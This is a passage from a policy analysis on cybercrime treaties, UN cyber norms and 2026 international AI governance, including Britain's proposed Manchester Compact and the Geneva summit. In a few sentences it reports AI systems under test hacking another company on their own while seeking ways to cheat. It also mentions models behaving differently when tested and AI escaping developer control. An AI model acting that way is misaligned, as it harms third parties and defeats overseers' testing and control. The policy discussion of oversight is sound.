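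| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Hacking, interception, damage to data and systems, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | 82 parties by June 2026, including the United States and Japan but not Russia, China or India | A state may refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, but police can sometimes obtain data stored abroad without asking the other state |
| Telecommunications regulations revised in Dubai, 2012 | Network security and spam; content explicitly excluded | 89 of 144 eligible states signed at the conference, including Russia and China but not the United States, Britain or India | Each state has the right to regulate its telecommunications |
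| UN expert reports, 2013 and 2015 | Harmful acts by states, especially against critical infrastructure | Experts from 15 and then 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China; states do not sign such reports | Sovereignty applies to state conduct online and to equipment on a state's territory |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | Most of the Budapest crimes, plus grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering | 96 signatures and 3 ratifications by December 4, 2026; the United States has not signed | States must not interfere in each other's affairs or do police work on each other's territory |

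The members of the Budapest Convention pass similar laws against hacking and help each other collect digital evidence. Russia helped draft the convention but never signed it. From 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against Article 32, calling it a threat to sovereignty. The article lets police obtain data stored in another member country without that country's permission if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. Seger points out that ministers had accepted the same provision at a meeting in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia really stayed out because most members did not share its ideas about controlling information, but he is not a neutral source, having spent years promoting the treaty.

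Other countries objected to who had written the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that many people in the Global South saw the treaty as European "in name and spirit", much as some later saw AI safety as a project of rich countries. Russia and China used this complaint to win support from nonaligned states, according to Lawfare. At least seven African countries still joined the convention between December 2023 and June 2025.

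Russia, China and several Arab states proposed at a conference in Dubai that each government have the right to regulate its "national internet segment". They withdrew the proposal, but the conference still ended in a split. American negotiators objected even to the short article on spam, because a government cannot filter spam without looking at content. The sentence on sovereignty was already in the 1988 regulations, so it was probably not why 55 governments did not sign the new version.

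Governments found it easier to agree on how they should treat each other. In 2013 the UN experts accepted that international law applies online, as Western states wanted, and that sovereignty does too, as Russia and China wanted. Two years later they added eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. The General Assembly endorsed the norms in December 2015. That month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack Seger attributes to Russia.

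### How the UN cybercrime convention works

Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a cybercrime treaty in 2019. Russia's 2021 draft, in an unofficial translation published by the newspaper Kommersant, sets out offences and "other unlawful acts" in 24 articles, while the adopted treaty defines crimes in 11. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’ and ‘discrediting the authorities’* reports that the adopted treaty covers hacking and fraud instead. Walker and Oliveira's *The final call* (2024) reports that Iran called for votes on removing human rights safeguards near the end of the talks and lost every one. Seger reports that Russia sided with Iran.

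Members must make the listed acts crimes and give their police powers to preserve data, demand it from companies, search computers and intercept communications. Police can use most of these powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, and companies must keep an interception secret. Members also help each other obtain electronic evidence of any "serious crime". The text reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) defines this as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

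Suppose a country punishes insulting the president with five years in prison, and its police ask a neighbouring country for a critic's emails. The neighbour may refuse if the insult is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good grounds to think the request is meant to punish the critic for her political opinions. But if the neighbour has a similar law and wants to help, her protection depends mostly on the courts of two countries whose governments both want to silence such criticism. Article 6 forbids using the convention to suppress freedom of expression, but Article 24 leaves the safeguards on police powers to each member's own law, which must respect that member's human rights obligations.

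Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony, declared on ratifying the convention that it would apply it in line with its own constitution and laws, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. It also opted out of settling disputes with other members through arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

Truthout's *UN cybercrime treaty could facilitate government repression* warned before the treaty's adoption that it would expand cross-border surveillance without adequately protecting people. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo found that the treaty's safeguards as a whole go beyond those in earlier UN crime treaties. Both can be right, because safeguards help little if governments ignore them. The criticism of the treaty's scope also applies in part to the Budapest Convention, whose members can already help each other collect electronic evidence of any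 crime. The bigger change is in who belongs, since the 72 states that signed in Hanoi in October 2025 included Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to GI-TOC, a research group on organized crime. Germany, Canada, India and Estonia signed in 2026.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, says countries can sign until December 31, 2026. Its value for investigators depends heavily on the United States, where companies store most of the data that foreign police want. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote one organization's estimate that the treaty's practical value would be "close to zero" without American participation. According to Meduza, Russia itself planned to ratify only with reservations.

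Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol that would add crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to criminalize the deliberate spread of false information using AI. It also wants to make companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's proposed crimes include extremism, public disorder and statements about history. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before they agree to new crimes. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo doubt that Russia can win enough support, but the proposals show how governments could use a treaty about hacking to reopen the argument about online content.

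### A permanent forum with the old disagreement

Governments also set up a permanent UN forum on state behaviour online, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. It took over the eleven norms from the temporary groups that preceded it. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a continuing split between governments that want to apply the existing norms and others that want binding obligations. Russia pressed for binding agreements at the July session, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The forum decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision.

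The forum's two working groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on December 7–11, 2026. They would benefit from outside help, because private companies and researchers run or repair much of the internet. But when 92 organizations applied to take part, governments blocked 50. Any single government could block an applicant without giving a reason.

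The forum's chair also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. This may help governments connect the two subjects, but it could also lead to the same disputes in both.

### How a network failure becomes a national threat

Officials can treat the same computer problem as a technical fault, a crime or an attack on the nation. Hansen and Nissenbaum used securitization theory to study how officials come to treat it as an attack on the nation. The Copenhagen School had argued in 1998 that cyber threats had little effect on other areas of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this was out of date, because the United States and NATO had since built institutions around those threats. They found that officials win support by presenting a threat to computer networks as a threat to something people already want to defend, such as the economy, the nation or the state.

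Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three ways of framing computer networks as a security issue. In **hypersecuritization**, officials warn that an attack on one network could set off a chain of disasters, bringing down power, banks and transport almost at once. Nothing on this scale had happened, so critics could call the warnings exaggerated, but they could not show that such a disaster would never happen. **Everyday security practices** connect these scenarios to familiar experiences such as credit card fraud. They also make ordinary users partly responsible, since a careless person's computer can be used in an attack. In **technification**, officials present the problem as one for neutral experts, which makes political choices harder to challenge.

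The main case is Estonia, where the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn in spring 2007. Many Russian-speaking residents saw the move as a threat to their culture and status. Attackers then disabled the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. Officials spoke of a threat to Estonia's independence, and the *New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. NATO sent specialists and later backed a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, but it did not invoke its mutual defence clause, and nobody could prove that the Russian state was responsible. Once officials had called the hackers terrorists, the government's account in the international press no longer included the grievances of Russian speakers.

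That June, a server failure in Denmark kept 20,000 people from receiving their medication. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention the failure only to show how much people depend on computers, but it may well have put more people in danger than the attacks on Estonia did. Nobody called it a war, because there was no enemy. Specialists in the 1990s had used the term "cyberspace safety" for dangers that come from the unpredictability of computers themselves, which a government looking for foreign attackers can easily miss.

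Hansen and Nissenbaum acknowledge that their evidence may have a Western bias because most of it comes from the United States. They interpret what officials and newspapers said, so they cannot show how much of the later spending resulted from this language and how much from the attacks.

### Is cyberspace like the high seas?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, opposes dividing the internet among states. His article *Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019) proposes treating it as a global commons. In the Internet Governance Project's *The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace* (2024), he compares it to the high seas, which no country owns, and calls attempts to impose territorial sovereignty "regressive and authoritarian". He argues that the internet's own institutions already work across borders and respond better to its users than governments could. In *Hague keynote sovereignty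 in cyberspace* (Mueller, 2020), he warns that competition for control pushes states towards either "national digital islands" or one global ruler.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, disputes the prevailing view that sovereignty must apply to the internet because practically all of its equipment and users are on some state's territory. One of his reasons is that current international law has no safeguards to stop governments from splitting the internet into national networks.

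The comparison with the sea also has a practical weakness. Someone who loses their savings to online fraud needs police and a court, and the institutions that manage internet addresses have neither. Mueller is more convincing about the dangers of full national control than about who would replace the state in cases like this.

### What governments gained and what individuals lost

The UN norms address attacks between states more than any other danger. Governments can now cite an agreed standard when they accuse each other, although the attack on Ukraine's power grid shows that a voluntary norm may do little to restrain them. Cross-border evidence also gained attention, and the cybercrime convention could help countries without modern laws investigate fraud and child abuse.

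States also gained more control over data. Under Article 36, a state does not have to hand over personal data if its own data protection law forbids it, and a state that receives data needs permission before passing it to a third country. People whose governments have good privacy laws therefore have some protection from foreign police.

She has much less protection from her own government. The convention requires states to create surveillance powers but lets them decide much of the detail of how those powers are limited. It is not yet in force, so there is no evidence that it has helped anyone persecute a critic. Even once it is, its effects will be hard to separate from those of the national censorship and surveillance laws that many members already had.

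National control does little to solve the problem of flaws in shared software. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. It exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had used for spying before somebody published the agency's tools. Reporting the flaw earlier would have protected Windows users everywhere, but the agency would have lost a way into foreign computers. The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 have made such flaws more dangerous.

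Independent researchers find many such flaws, often without asking the system's owner first. The convention protects "authorized testing", and another of its articles recognizes the work of security researchers, but Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that companies still fear prosecutions. A researcher may then keep quiet about a flaw, which leaves everyone who uses the software less safe.

### Response teams that kept working together

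Technical specialists have often cooperated while diplomats argued about definitions. Many countries have computer emergency response teams, which warn people about attacks and help them recover. Teams in the Asia-Pacific region founded a network called APCERT in 2003. Its members have included China's national team and teams from Taiwan. Members have held joint exercises through years of political tension.

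This works partly because the teams can exchange facts without settling the larger dispute. If a Japanese team finds infected computers in China, it can send their addresses to the Chinese team, which can ask the owners to remove the malware. Neither team has to decide who wrote the malware or which political opinions are harmful. In the 2015 norms, governments agreed not to attack each other's response teams or use their own teams to attack others.

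Politics can still disrupt cooperation. FIRST, the global association of response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Teams also rarely publish what they share, so the public can see from membership lists and exercises that they stay in contact, but not how many attacks they prevent. Even so, governments valued such contacts enough to create a UN directory of people to call during an incident. Russia wants to improve the directory, and EU Cyber Direct considers turning it into a working crisis tool one of the new forum's most plausible near-term achievements.

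### When each state defines the threat

An AI agreement could attract more governments if each were free to decide what counts as harmful, but people could then have less protection from their own governments. China's AI standards, for example, already treat "undermining national unity" as a risk. If governments promised to help each other investigate "harmful uses of AI" without defining the term, a state could ask for the chat history of someone who had used a foreign chatbot to write a protest leaflet.

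The cybercrime convention only partly supports this. Its membership became broad, but its list of crimes stayed fairly narrow, mainly because a coalition of democracies insisted on specific offences and safeguards. Its weak points are the general category of "serious crime" and the reliance on national law. The protocol could widen them, and China's proposal on false information would apply directly to AI. Negotiators who want to protect people from their own state therefore have reason to prefer a list of specific acts, such as stealing a model, to a broad term like "harmful".

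A treaty modelled on cybercrime law would do little about loss of control, however narrowly governments defined the crimes, because the main offences in the convention require intent. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may do serious damage that no one intended.

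## Can a concern for shared safety return, and can it be combined with sovereignty?

In November 2026, nine months after governments endorsed a New Delhi declaration that does not mention risk, British prime minister Andy Burnham made controlling AI his main goal for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Shortly before he took office that summer, *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, by Manthorpe, found that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. A government can therefore return to treating AI as a shared safety issue within months. However, the wish for national control of AI also grew in 2026, and the renewed concern about shared dangers has so far produced more talks and proposals than rules.

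### The events that brought danger back

The year's first warning concerned hacking. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for tests. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* reports that Mythos also found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and that Britain's finance minister told banks to prepare for a major security event.

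In June, the US order against Anthropic's newest models pushed opinion abroad in the other direction. Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who feared losing access to powerful models and urged their governments to act. At the same time, others were worried about what such models could do.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Companies already use AI agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that this could create a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. If people no longer had to take part, the process would be "recursive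 self-improvement". The institute expects that faster progress could leave too little time to test new models, but it also sees reasons progress might slow.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither his employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Burnham about such dangers, he acknowledged "risks to national security". That answer concerned the security of the state rather than the threat to humanity Hubinger had described.

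Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. In late November an attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, though his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this.

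The autumn attacks are evidence of misuse, which a government could respond to by improving its own defences, whereas automated AI research raises the question of whether anyone can keep control of the result. Both concerns apply to a case that a PoliticsHome opinion article calls the first of its kind. OpenAI admitted that AI systems it was testing had hacked another company on their own while looking for ways to cheat.

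The warnings came so close together that it is hard to say which changed ministers' minds. They may have worked as a series of focusing events, each making the next harder to dismiss.

### Talks in Shenzhen and a compact for Manchester

The United States and China responded first, with the dialogue on AI and the channel for incidents that they set up in September. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Donald Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By November, after talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

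Burnham's plans also grew over the autumn. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September he offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, less than two years after Britain took the word "safety" out of its AI institute's name. He hopes G20 leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027.

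The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Governments could therefore sign the compact and still have no way to comply with its first guardrail. They could carry out the second and third now, because a company can report an incident or admit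 an inspector without solving the technical problem.

The four guardrails cover loss of control, misuse and secrecy. They leave out dependence on foreign suppliers and include no commitment to give poorer countries better access to AI. Britain may have to add something on both to win over the G20 members India, Brazil and South Africa. The United States is a bigger obstacle, since the G20 works by consensus and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, apart from his vague remark after Shenzhen.

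Waiting for the G20 also delays legislation at home. Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ritchie thinks the case for the binding rules Labour promised in 2024 rested mostly on what AI might do in the future, but that this future has now arrived. The government does plan to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the bill is aimed at the organizations that hackers attack, not at frontier AI developers.

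### Whose control is "human control"?

"Human control" can mean that people can understand, correct and stop an AI system, whatever country they live in. It can also mean that a government decides what happens with AI on its territory. A model may be under one kind of control without the other. In June, Washington had enough power over Anthropic's models to cut off foreign users, but people understood the models no better than before. A government could own the data centre, the model and the company that trained it, and still be unable to tell whether the model was deceiving its operators.

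Burnham uses both meanings. His core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and he told MPs that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development. He also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The two are compatible as long as a government uses its authority to make developers keep their systems correctable, but they conflict if it uses that authority to get a powerful system sooner.

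Earlier in 2026 his party colleague Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, meant national control. She said in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, so Britain needed "greater sovereign control" over the technology. In April she had also called for Britain to work with allies as it built up its own AI sector, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). She proposed supporting British companies, which would give Britain more say over who profits from AI but would not necessarily make any system easier to correct.

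Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, raised a third concern. Speaking for about 40 countries in July, he asked for AI that puts human beings at the centre and is firmly anchored in human rights. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. People need protection from government control of AI as well as from uncontrolled AI systems.

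| Speaker, 2026 | Who should be in control | What would come under rules |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham | People in general, through elected governments | Developers' openness, outside checks and the ability to intervene |
| Kendall | Britain | Little; she mainly proposed support for British companies |
| Trump, in September | The US president | Whatever the president decides |
| China's account of the Shenzhen talks | "Human control", without saying whose | Not specified |
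| Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary, after the talks | People taking part in military decisions | Military uses of AI |
| Rösti, for about 40 countries | Individuals with rights | Surveillance and disinformation, including by states |

Bessent gave the most specific version. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. The agreement he described would also let each army use as much AI as it liked, provided a person approved the decision.

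Governments can easily agree to the phrase because it is vague. A Chinese official can accept "human control" while Beijing requires chatbots to avoid forbidden political subjects, since a chatbot that reliably obeys the censor is under control in both senses. The first guardrail, originally worded as AI that "does what we want", has the same weakness because a government may take "we" to mean itself. Negotiators could reduce the ambiguity by naming an ability that inspectors can test, such as operators' ability to shut down a model during a task.

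### A separate track for advanced AI

Governments could try to serve both aims by splitting the AI summits into two tracks, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed shortly before the Paris summit. One track would deal only with advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. It would bring together the countries that lead in developing these systems and the main AI companies. The other track would include many more countries and look at how AI can serve the public.

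A country might qualify for the advanced track through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its experts, or the rules it has made or is preparing. Countries in that track would set their own agenda, and the host would set the agenda for the wider track. For continuity, Velasco and colleagues suggest a small permanent secretariat, joint planning by the previous, current and next hosts, and meetings between summits to check on earlier promises. Such meetings might have saved the Seoul ministers' plan to identify risk thresholds.

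The proposal's obvious drawback is that it would exclude most governments from discussions of the gravest risks, which was one of the complaints about Bletchley and Seoul. Members of the advanced track would also choose future hosts, and only they could bid to host. Companies would help set the terms on which governments oversee them, although Velasco and colleagues also suggest observer status for companies.

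A small group of governments is easier to justify for loss of control than for most risks, because few developers matter there. Excluded governments would have more reason to accept the group if it published its findings and let other countries' experts see how it tested models. But under the proposal, each host would keep the final say over what its summit produced, so a host that cared little about safety could leave safety out.

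In September the United States and China created something like an advanced track with two members. The wider idea also has a well-placed supporter in Henry de Zoete, one of the proposal's main authors, who now directs the institute preparing standards for Burnham's G20 talks.

### Testing as a form of sovereignty

A country that can judge foreign models itself depends less on what their makers tell it. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told then prime minister Rishi Sunak how quickly AI was improving. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even the company heads.

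tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, counts the institute among early bets that can bring Britain economic growth and international leverage. He wants the next one to be on verification, which generally means checking whether developers or governments are keeping their promises. An AI agreement would need such checks, and countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing might prefer a third country to carry them out. Burnham has offered to share the institute's expertise with other governments, so a national capacity can also protect people abroad.

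The main objection is that testing requires access to the models. AJ Bell cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. The institute has no legal right to examine models, so it relies on the companies' goodwill, as an ordinary customer relies on a supplier. Britain could make testing a condition of selling AI to its public services. A small country could join others in doing the same, or examine open-weight models.

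Testing also has technical limits. Testers may find a dangerous fault and warn a government about it, but a clean result does not prove that a model is safe, especially if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

### An African institute

Segun and colleagues combine safety and sovereignty more directly than any of the British proposals. They define AI safety broadly, as protection against serious threats to people and the environment, and count foreign control of African technology among the dangers. They describe American and Chinese companies' expansion on the continent as something of a "digital land grab", citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres.

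Their plan calls for human rights protection, tests in African languages, an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI and a yearly African Union forum on safety and security. A joint institute would let countries share scarce experts and computing power. The continent already has computer incident response teams, so it would not have to build everything from scratch.

An African institute would have trouble getting access to unreleased American models, but it could test the products that people in Africa already use. Researchers in California might never notice if a health chatbot gave sound advice in English but repeated a vaccine rumour in Hausa. Segun and colleagues recall that false rumours led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so such a fault could lead to deaths. Developers elsewhere would benefit too, by learning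 about errors that their own tests had missed.

The plan may be too broad, because an institute responsible for elections, jobs, the climate and extreme risks could spread a small staff thinly. The institute's independence matters even more. Segun and colleagues report that the Nigerian government asked Twitter in 2022 for access that would let it delete posts it disliked. If governments that make such requests ran the institute, they could use "safety" to justify censorship and "sovereignty" to resist complaints from abroad. Putting human rights first in the plan helps if the institute can publish criticism of the governments that fund it.

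### What can middle powers do together?

Manthorpe calls Britain the leading "middle power" in AI, meaning a country with real influence but far less than the United States or China. Middle powers could test models together, set the same conditions for government purchases and warn each other about faults. They could also share computing power, so that a single foreign order would do less damage.

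Countries that buy AI would have to overcome their own rivalries to make demands together. Britain, France, India and the United Arab Emirates all want AI investment, so each may hesitate to offend a company choosing where to build a data centre. Their demands could also backfire if a supplier's government treated them as hostile. Above all, buyers have no leverage over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

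### Would a national model give a country influence?

A country that builds its own model can gain some influence over foreign developers. Its engineers will be better able to recognize misleading safety claims. If the model is a usable alternative, the country can also refuse an unsafe foreign product, and under the two-track proposal its capabilities might earn it a seat in the smaller group. But a model well behind the frontier gives the country little to bargain with, and does not by itself change how a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou works.

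An example with invented numbers shows why another developer may even make matters worse. Suppose five foreign developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a severe accident that crosses borders, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

If a sixth country builds an equally powerful and equally risky model, the figure rises to about 5.9 percent. If the country instead spends its money on testing that halves the risk at two of the five, the figure falls to about 3.9 percent.

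The example assumes that the national model is as dangerous as the others, though most would be weaker. It also assumes that developers give testers access and act on what they find. A country that fears being cut off still has good reason to want its own model. But it would probably do more to reduce the danger from other people's models by paying for testing, setting conditions on purchases and joining talks with the governments that can regulate the developers.

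### What has the United Nations produced?

The UN has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In 2025, the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The panel is meant to summarize the evidence for governments each year without prescribing policy. These summaries could help countries that have no testing institute and do not want to rely on Britain's. But the panel cannot demand access to a laboratory, and neither body can bind a government or a company.

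The first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described its central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. The dangers missing from the New Delhi text in February were therefore back on the agenda of a worldwide meeting five months later, before Coxon resigned and before the autumn attacks. One result of the meeting was Rösti's statement for some 40 countries, which committed nobody to a rule.

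Some researchers want the UN to do much more. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a global AI safety system centred on the UN. It covers extreme risks and equal access together, and criticizes export controls for making cooperation harder. It also cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press interest.

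A UN system would address the complaint that a few rich countries decide what counts as dangerous. But it would need the support of a US government that rejects global governance of AI, and reaching agreement among more than 190 states could take years.

### Geneva in June 2027

The next AI summit will be in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has thus returned to a summit's official aims, although the phrase refers only to how people use AI, not to how companies develop it. The Swiss government has left room in the plan for new developments.

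Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate preparations for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit, in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

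Several groups are trying to fill in the agenda for the Geneva summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records calls for open infrastructure that outsiders can audit and for tools that remain useful after the summit. In November the foundation's head, Daniel Stauffacher, spoke in Wuzhen, China, about extreme AI risks and preparations for Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where participants discussed how to hold governments and companies to their commitments. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey (2026) warned that the summit must produce more than a nice group photo.

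The Swiss government's August announcement mentions neither loss of control nor dependence on foreign suppliers. Switzerland could still put both on the agenda for Geneva, five months before G20 leaders are due to consider the Manchester Compact. If governments at Geneva agreed on how developers should report incidents, Britain could take that text to the G20. Another general statement about innovation and trust would leave Burnham to start from his four guardrails.
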